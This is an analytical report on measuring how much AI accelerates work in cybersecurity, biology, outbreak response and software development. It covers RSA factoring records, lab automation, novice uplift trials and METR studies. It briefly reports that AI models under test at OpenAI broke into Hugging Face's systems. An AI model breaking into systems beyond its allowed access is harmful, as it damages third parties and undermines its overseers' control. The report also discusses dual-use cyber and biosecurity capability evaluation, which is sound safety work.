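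Epoch AI's review treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Skeptics who said the two models were equally good were relying on tests of an early version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

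Arriving seven months ahead of the trend is also a kind of speed gain. If the trend was reliable, attackers would have had models this good by the end of 2026 anyway, but defenders lost seven months of preparation.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws published across 21 organizations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on finding them, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

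Reports from users differ. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers but didn't see it find any entirely new class of flaw. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. That is weaker evidence, because recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

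Palo Alto Networks reported that AI models, including Mythos and some from OpenAI, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The year measures effort rather than elapsed time, and a team of seventeen people could also do the work in about three weeks. The result therefore doesn't show that the models made testing at least 17 times faster.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and more accurate judgments of which flaws are serious. This can speed up a whole security team even if the model finds no additional flaws. For example, if staff need an hour to check each suspected flaw, they spend ten hours per confirmed flaw when one report in ten is correct, but only two when half are. If checking is the bottleneck, the team then confirms flaws five times as fast.

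Mozilla's comparison suggests that a well-funded team could have found the same flaws. However, some of these flaws had survived for years in heavily tested software, so people had already had plenty of time to find them. Perhaps nobody had looked closely at the right lines of code, or perhaps the flaws were too subtle for most people who did. Asking what experts could have done with more time doesn't tell us which explanation is right, because it assumes they would have looked in the right place.

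### The RSA records of September 2026

RSA is a widely used encryption method. Its public keys contain a very large number, the product of two secret prime numbers. Computers can multiply the primes instantly, but finding the primes from their product, which is called factoring, takes too long for anyone to do if the number is large enough. Anyone who could factor the number could read messages meant for the key's owner.

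In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of large numbers to factor as a challenge. Regular factoring records are necessary to update recommended cryptographic key sizes, according to the computer scientist Nadia Heninger, quoted in SciTechDaily. Her team set the 2020 record by factoring a number of 829 bits (binary digits). According to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the job took tens of thousands of machines a few months, and would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

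The record stood until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, so anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

Early reports about Lu's record said that he hadn't used AI. A week later he published a technical account, which kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarizes in Slovak. AI agents had helped Lu adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once, but the mathematical method was already known. The main computation took about two weeks, and Lu valued the computing time at $414,000. He estimated that he had made the most expensive step about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known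 version.

Weis used Claude in the same way. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, more than twice the roughly 13 GPU-years Lu used. Weis finished a harder job sooner than Lu, so he must have run far more GPUs at once, about 1,100 on average. Comparing only elapsed times would therefore overstate the speed of his software.

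Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on the 2020 record, told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that factoring Lu's 862-bit number should cost about three times as much as factoring the 829-bit one and was "certainly feasible", so a well-funded team could have done it with the old software. It is less clear how much of the saving came from AI, because graphics processors have also improved and nobody has compared Lu's work with the same work done without agents.

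An encryption key protects a secret only by making an attack take too long, so whether an attack could succeed with more time is a poor guide to risk. Suppose an attacker would need 50 years to break a key, and the secret matters for ten. If better software makes the attack ten times faster, the attacker can break the key in five years, while the secret still matters, even though the mathematics hasn't changed. The owner can switch to a longer key, but that doesn't protect messages that somebody has already copied.

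Thomé's estimate also shows roughly how far faster software can move the limit. If the cost triples for every 33 extra bits, then an attacker who makes the work k times cheaper can afford about

33 × log(k) / log(3)

more bits for the same money. For k = 10, that is about 69 bits, and the record actually rose by 67. The close match is partly luck, since the teams had different budgets and equipment, but it suggests that a tenfold saving is enough to explain most of the jump.

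The saving in computation threatens old RSA keys but makes no practical difference to new ones. By the standard formula for how this method's computation grows with key size, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times as hard to break as the 896-bit number. Many older systems still use keys of that length, and a company with thousands of graphics processors could plausibly break one. Current practice calls for at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the records, estimates that a 2,048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to break as the 896-bit number. At the rate of the September record, that would take nearly a billion years, and a tenfold speedup would still leave about 100 million years. In *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Ivezic (2026) also considers 2,048-bit keys out of reach of ordinary computers.

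A result from November doesn't fit either category well. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging 1,024-bit signatures and found a cheaper way to factor keys. They changed the method, so this isn't a speed-only gain. But an attacker with enough money and patience could arguably have broken such keys already, so it isn't clearly a new capability either. Either way, the owner of an old key may face an attack that was previously too expensive.

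### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Defenders have also used AI to do work that few people could afford before. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written mathematical proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs use). A computer can check these proofs line by line. A proof can cover every input of a given kind, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. For example, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that certain test programs built from one library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

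The usual comparison is with seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer), which took experts 20 person-years to verify. The two figures don't give an acceleration factor, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, a much broader claim than the absence of certain memory errors. Person-years also measure labor, not elapsed time, and Claude can work on many libraries at once.

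A well-funded team could probably have written the library proofs too, since people had already done a harder one for seL4. But hardly anyone would have paid for them. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the work on seL4 would cost $4 million today, and volunteers maintain many open-source libraries. Even if each library took one person-year, 123 of them would keep a team of ten experts busy for more than twelve years, and the code would keep changing during that time. For the people who maintain these libraries, the proofs are therefore close to a new capability.

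A proof also changes the race between attack and response more than faster patching does. If a program can't make a certain kind of memory error, an attacker can't exploit one at any speed, so nobody has to detect the attack in time. But a proof covers only what someone thought to rule out. Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before it could complete the proof, so the proof doesn't protect anyone still running the old versions.

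## Automated laboratory work in biology

An AI agent that attacks or repairs software can do almost the whole job on a computer. Biology also requires growing cells, waiting for deliveries and moving liquids, so faster thinking speeds up only part of the work. Companies are now automating literature and database searches, experimental design and the analysis of results, and using robots to handle samples.

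Searching and analysis don't need a laboratory. Anthropic offers a research workbench called Claude Science, whose coordinating agent has more than 60 prepared skills and database connections and can hand work to other agents. But a quick search saves no time if somebody has to redo it. In a case study Anthropic published, scientists asked several AI agents to retrieve records from a public sequence database, and even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the scientists gave the agents a conventional retrieval program.

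The speedup in design depends heavily on the baseline. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, designing a small protein to bind to a chosen target has historically taken engineers months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude worked on this in a 48-hour session. But specialized design models had already cut the work to days or weeks of an expert's time, and Claude's job was to run such models. If an expert would have needed three weeks, Claude was about 10 times faster, a much smaller speedup than a comparison with months suggests. Claude also had up to 12,500 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 260 GPUs running throughout the session, which few laboratories could match.

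### An autonomous laboratory

Smith, Wong and colleagues joined these kinds of automation into a loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, designed experiments. Robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out and sent back the measurements, which GPT-5 used to design the next round.

The task was to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell contents, without growing living cells. The team used a harmless fluorescent protein, a standard test in this field. Each plate had 384 tiny wells, which held four copies each of 78 mixtures, plus controls. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. Over six months and six rounds, including follow-up tests, the laboratory tried about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

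The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, with a 27% higher yield. The record came from another group's published work, so the team wasn't comparing the two mixtures side by side in the same laboratory. When they tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it made only six in clearly visible amounts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result may not carry over to other proteins or systems.

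Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' procedures and changed some ingredients when early measurements were too noisy. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but with so many changes at once, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

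The study doesn't give an acceleration factor for AI either. OpenAI says an automated laboratory can run thousands of reactions while a human team runs dozens, but that describes the speed of the robots, which could also follow designs from people or older optimization software. Smith and colleagues believe the scale and speed would have been impossible without their system, though they had no comparison group to test this.

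The laboratory processed plates about twice as fast in the project's last three rounds as in its first three, with the same AI model. The first three rounds used 242 plates and took about four months, while the last three used 238 plates and took two. The gain presumably came from the staff solving early problems with the ingredients and the robots. A forecast based only on the model's abilities would have missed it.

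### The search by 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system included a long array of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

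Most of the speed came from running copies of the agent in parallel, since a database search is easy to divide. The agents worked about 20,000 hours in total, which would have taken a single agent more than two years.

Human scientists then tested the system in a laboratory. They found that infected bacteria copied the repeated DNA into short RNA molecules, which suggests that the DNA has a function. Nobody yet knows what that function is, and there is no evidence that the system can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives". Anthropic had formed the research group in the spring, and the search took less than a day of the months-long project. An instant search would have brought the announcement forward by at most a day.

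Researchers disagree about how much of the finding was Claude's. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said systems like Claude are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts".

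Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work had already described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the research, and thinks it more plausible that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

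The dispute affects whether the result counts as a new capability. If Mestre is right, a university team had already reached the same result, and the agents at most reached it faster. But he used Claude extensively during his doctorate, so his work wouldn't show what people can do without AI. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until he publishes his.

### A trial with novices

Neither project compared people working with AI to people working without it. The research organization Active Site did so in the summer of 2025, in a study described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

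The participants had eight weeks, with a four-hour session each weekday, to complete five tasks. Each task was harmless but required skills that worry biosecurity experts. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. On individual tasks, the clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

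The AI group's gains in speed came with better results on some tasks but not others. On the cell-growing task, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Across the three core tasks as a whole, the groups did not differ significantly in completion or speed. The AI group also ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones, partly because the models often suggested incorrect ingredients. The time to first order alone would therefore be a misleading measure of progress.

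The six-day figure probably overstates the gain in speed. The method counts people who never succeed as taking the whole study, so a higher success rate lowers the average even if nobody works faster. If a study lasts 60 days and everyone who succeeds does so on day 30, groups with success rates of 69% and 55% will have averages about four days apart.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect at the success rates it produced. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An after-the-fact analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. The AI group also got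 further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. With more time, the participants might have turned that progress into completions, or they might have got stuck at the same difficult steps.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger benefit on tasks done entirely on computers, where access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast makes sense if AI helps more with answering questions than with handling cells. Participants in Active Site's trial, with or without AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool. The trial mostly tested models from mid-2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so it can't show how much today's models would help a novice. Because it tested only novices,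 it also can't show how much any model would help an expert.

### Waiting, and waiting again after a failure

Steps such as growing cells and waiting for deliveries limit how much a whole project can speed up, as Amdahl's law describes. In the OpenAI–Ginkgo study, plates usually had to sit at a steady temperature for about 20 hours before the robots could measure the protein, and no improvement in GPT-5 would have shortened that wait.

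Projects can still be far from that limit. If all the plates in a round could have been incubated together, six rounds would have required only five days of waiting in a six-month project. The laboratory didn't have enough free equipment for that, and when it was busy the wait sometimes reached 30 hours. But most of the six months evidently went to other things, such as preparing ingredients, fixing problems and queuing for machines. Better planning and more robots can shorten all of these, so people who cite the slowness of biology may be overstating how close current projects are to the limit.

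Better advice can also save time without speeding up any step, because a failed experiment means starting again. If each attempt takes t days and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the average time to success is

t / q.

If each attempt takes ten days and one in four succeeds, success takes 40 days on average. Advice from an AI that raises the success rate to one in two cuts the average to 20 days, although the cells grow no faster. At best, advice makes the first attempt succeed, which takes ten days, so the acceleration factor can't exceed 1/q, where q is the original success rate. In this example, the limit is 4.

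Robots can save time by running attempts in parallel. With a one-in-four success rate, eight attempts side by side have a 90% chance of producing at least one success within the first ten days. This works only when the attempts fail for separate reasons. If all eight use the same wrong ingredient, they will all fail.

Active Site's trial gives this argument some support, since the AI group needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully. The number of attempts didn't differ significantly on the other tasks. An evaluator measuring how much time AI saves would need to count failures as well as time each step, and run the study long enough for people to fail and try again.

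### How quickly health authorities can respond

The time authorities need to respond to an outbreak doesn't depend on whether it began naturally, by accident or as an attack. In each case, they have to notice unusual illness, identify the cause and limit its spread. Once an illness is spreading, its pace depends on biology and how people behave, so faster laboratory work beforehand doesn't speed up the outbreak. Preparation time matters mainly if somebody could have noticed the preparation. Faster research could still give authorities less time to notice warning signs and update their defenses.

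Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every 3.5 days, acting a week earlier means dealing with a quarter as many cases. In 2021, public health experts proposed the 7-1-7 target: seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven days to complete the first response. Aaron Bochner and colleagues later examined 41 outbreaks and similar events in five countries and found that only about a quarter met all three parts of the target.

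Vaccines take much longer to develop. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on January 11, 2020. The dates for Moderna's vaccine show which stages of development took the most time.

| Stage of Moderna's vaccine | Days |
|---|---|
| Published sequence to final vaccine design | 2 |
| Final design to first injection of a volunteer | 63 |
| First injection to US authorization | 277 |
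| Total | 342 |

An AI that designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days it took to develop and authorize it. Trials took most of that time, because researchers had to recruit tens of thousands of volunteers, give two doses four weeks apart, and wait until enough people in the comparison group had fallen ill. The US regulator also wanted at least half of the participants followed for two months after their last dose.

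The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants a vaccine to be ready for initial authorization and large-scale production within 100 days after a new pandemic threat is recognized. The G7 countries backed the goal in 2021. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in a modeling study that meeting it for COVID-19 could have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths.

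Trials run like those in 2020 could hardly fit into 100 days, since the four weeks between doses and two months of follow-up alone take about 88. CEPI's plan therefore moves much of the work to before the outbreak. It calls for a library of partly tested vaccines against whole virus families and networks of hospitals ready to start trials. It also calls for research on blood tests that indicate whether a vaccine is working, so that regulators needn't wait for volunteers to fall ill.

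AI could help a lot with this preparation, for example by proposing designs for the library, and this work has no deadline before an outbreak. During an outbreak, AI could speed up the analysis of trial data or spot unusual patterns in hospital records. But it can't make people develop immunity sooner, and vaccines still have to reach people after they are authorized. Roughly one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations.

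Attackers and defenders face similar limits, since both depend on living things and physical supplies. Defenders also face delays from regulation, manufacturing and the need to win public trust, which AI research tools barely affect. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favor attackers, strengthening defenses in the meantime, and preparing public health plans for when prevention fails. Delaying access is useful in biology because a vaccine library takes years to build.

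### Checks on DNA orders and automated laboratories

Some safeguards don't depend on defenders acting faster than attackers. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the requested DNA before shipping. A group of suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has coordinated voluntary screening since 2009. In 2024 the US government adopted a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it.

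Suppliers screen orders before filling them, as a broker checks a trade before placing it, so a customer who designs experiments ten times as fast still has to wait for approval. But faster design can mean more orders, and specialists have to review the ones that software flags. Suppose a supplier receives 1,000 orders a day, flags 1% of them and spends two hours on each flagged order. The reviews take 20 hours a day, enough work for two to three full-time reviewers. If automated laboratories multiply the orders by ten, the supplier needs 25 reviewers. Otherwise, honest customers wait longer and press the reviewers to hurry.

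An automated laboratory that accepts outside customers can apply similar checks. It can verify the person or institution behind an account, including when an AI agent places the order, and refuse work that it isn't equipped or willing to do. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that high-risk uses of AI, including some biological design work, have independent review, auditable logs and approval rules that match the risk.

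The OpenAI–Ginkgo laboratory already had a structure that would suit safety checks, although the team built it for reliability. GPT-5 could choose only from listed ingredients and permitted amounts, and when it suggested new ingredients, people decided which to buy. The software check missed one design that broke the rule on total volume, and the team tightened the check only after the robots had run that plate. A safety check built the same way could have similar gaps, and laboratories would rely on it more as they automate loading and buying, because fewer people would be there to notice a strange request.

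A laboratory can also limit what it handles. According to Recul, Anthropic's new laboratory works only at the two lowest biosafety levels and with no pathogens that infect humans. Faster agents don't weaken that limit, but it applies only to that laboratory. Similarly, a supplier or laboratory that turns a customer away can't stop them from trying another unless the others run the same checks or the companies share warnings.

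## Measuring how much AI speeds people up

Apart from the trial with laboratory novices, few of the AI speedups described so far were measured by comparing people who used AI with similar people who didn't. Many are estimates by the company that makes the AI, or comparisons with someone else's earlier record. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the effect directly by timing software developers, and it found that the developers' own estimates of the speedup were badly wrong.

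### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 16 developers working on large open-source projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting one task into several.

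Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers were decent at judging time in general. They predicted fairly accurately which jobs would take longer, and they recorded the working times that revealed the slowdown. But developers do each job only once, with AI or without it, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way.

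Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code. Amdahl's formula assumes that the steps AI doesn't speed up don't change, but here AI added new steps, which can cancel the gain.

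The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of 2026, and Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could reverse the result. They also warned that the slowdown might not apply to small projects or unfamiliar code. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup.

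It also measured working time, which excludes the time finished work spent waiting for a colleague's review. A threat model needs elapsed time, because responders can act during those waiting hours.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Its February update (METR, 2026) covers 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

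METR called the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

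A trial can miss a large speedup if developers withhold some tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, an acceleration factor of 2.8. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no speedup. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true effect.

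AI agents also made the time spent on a task harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If the agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it, the task takes ten minutes of labor but over an hour of elapsed time. An employer saves most of the labor cost, but someone who must respond before the task is finished still has more than an hour.

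Another method produced far higher figures. In an analysis of transcripts from the same month, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff saved time by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit and doubts that someone who saves time by a factor of ten creates ten times as much value.

### Speed and value

When AI reduces the effort a task takes, people start doing tasks they would previously have skipped. METR tried to separate this effect from true speedups in a survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers (value). The median answer was a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain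 in value, depending on the question's wording.

METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website in four hours. Without AI, it would have taken 120 hours, or 30 times as long. Suppose the academic spends the other 36 hours of the week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours instead of 40, so AI made the academic 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only as much as the four hours of ordinary work it replaced, the value of the week's work hasn't changed.

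In a note from May, METR (2026) ranked three ways of measuring the gain:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

Old tasks are the ones a person would have done without AI, and new tasks are the ones they choose once they have it. In the website example, the old tasks are 40 hours of ordinary work, so uplift on old tasks is 1, while uplift on new tasks is 3.9. Uplift in value lies between these two figures. The academic could have kept to ordinary work, so the website was presumably worth at least the four hours it took. But the academic would not have spent 120 hours on it without AI, so it must be worth less than that. This reasoning assumes that people choose their tasks sensibly. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where uplift on new tasks is much greater than uplift in value.

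A speed-only gain is an uplift on old tasks, since the work stays the same. If METR's ranking is right, this is the smallest of the three uplifts, so a survey that asks people how much faster AI makes them will tend to overstate it. METR suspects that Anthropic staff have overestimated their gains this way in the company's surveys.

The survey's figures for value may be too high as well. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

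### More code, but how much more research

How much people produce is easier to measure than how much their work is worth. Anthropic reported that on average its contributors each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Researchers disagree about how much this increase speeds up the company's research.

One way to estimate the effect is to assume that code and everything else a researcher does, such as planning experiments, matter equally and can partly replace each other. If code output grows by a factor of c and other work by a factor of n, research grows by a factor of

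√(c × n).

If people produce eight times as much code and their other work doesn't change, research grows about 2.8-fold. But AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function, and people are tempted to use it to build things that hardly matter. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines and half of the resulting code is barely useful, useful code grows only about 2.7-fold and research about 1.6-fold.

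The answer also changes if code can't replace other work at all. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. Even if coding now took no time, they could do only twice as much of everything else, and would need only twice as much code to go with it. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that at least three quarters of it was surplus.

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, even though they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. Counting lines per hour would have shown a speedup of roughly a quarter. Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial, point out that earlier field studies, which found gains of 14% to 51%, counted lines, code submissions or similar outputs. AI companies have better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent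 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What common tests of AI measure

Most tests of AI models don't involve people working with AI. Many measure a pass rate, the share of tasks a model completes, which doesn't account for time.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take people, not how long they take the model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes or two days to finish a task that takes people four hours. If a new version did the same tasks ten times as fast, its horizon wouldn't change.

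Equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For the models, tasks that took people two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that took 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

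Models may also do worse in real work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the METR-scale estimates from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but it would be hard to explain such a large gap by extrapolation error alone.

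*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) comes closer to measuring speed. It set eight open-ended AI research tasks to 20 models and 24 human experts. Each participant proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same for all participants, writes the code and runs the experiments one at a time on a single graphics processor. *TasteVal* then compares how many hours of processor time each participant needs to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, the model needs about 17 hours of processor time where the expert needs 40.

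That doesn't make the model 2.3 times as fast, because the count excludes time when the processor is idle. A model that takes three hours between experiments gets the same result as one that takes a minute, provided the whole attempt takes no more than 120 hours. The model's advantage also comes from choosing better experiments rather than carrying out the same method faster, much as good advice in a biology laboratory reduces the number of failed attempts.

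Looking only at final scores would miss most of the improvement in leading models on TasteVal. Their efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of accelerating.

TasteVal's tasks are easier to check than most research, and frontier research rarely comes with a reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.

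### What a test for speed would report

A test for speed-only risk would time a whole process with and without AI, to the same standard. For a dangerous process, testers could use a harmless substitute that needs similar skills, as the trial with laboratory novices did. They would also report which steps AI didn't shorten and the response time the process would have to beat.

Average times can hide the most important result, which is how many teams finish before responders can stop them. Suppose 20 teams attempt a process that responders can stop after 14 days. Without AI, the teams take 30 days on average and one finishes within 14. With AI, they take 24 days on average, but eight finish within 14. The acceleration factor is only 1.25, but eight times as many teams finish in time.

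Counting the teams that finish in time also avoids a problem in the trial with laboratory novices, where failures could make a higher success rate look like higher speed.

Testers would also have to keep the response time up to date, because AI can speed up defenders too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. That was one step of the response, so a tester would still need to know how long the rest took.

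CSIS proposes that evaluations of dangerous capabilities report six things:

- the harmful outcome and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the skills and resources the actor already has
- the bottleneck that the AI removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise
- the human interventions and physical constraints that remain
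- whether the same capability could also help defenders.

This covers most of what a speed test needs, including the steps that AI doesn't affect. It also includes the actor, which matters because a state and a novice would take different amounts of time even without AI. But it leaves out how long defenders take. An evaluator could report that an attack had become five times as fast and that AI also helps defenders, without saying whether the attacker or the defenders would finish first.

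CSIS also pictures an actor climbing a ladder toward a gate, the point at which harm becomes feasible. The picture works well for new capabilities, where AI supplies a missing rung, but less well for a speed-only gain, because the actor could already reach the gate and now gets there sooner. CSIS already counts a substantial increase in speed as dangerous, so the proposal needs a way to show time on the ladder more than it needs a new principle.

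### Cost, weak baselines and results that expire

Such tests would be expensive, mostly because people have to do the work without AI. Each attempt by a TasteVal expert cost $9,123 on average, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. A proposal on the web forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests choosing about 50 tasks every few months and reporting speedups by type of task, to show where the bottlenecks are. It estimates that testing a new model on these tasks would cost around $10,000, but that would pay for only about one attempt by a TasteVal expert. METR expects trials to get even more expensive, since the effort of doing tasks without AI keeps growing.

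METR is considering several new designs, including shorter trials with better pay and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. It might also give everyone a fixed task. Fixed tasks are less realistic for studying productivity because developers normally choose their own work. But they suit a speed test well, because the threat model already specifies the process and developers can't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most.

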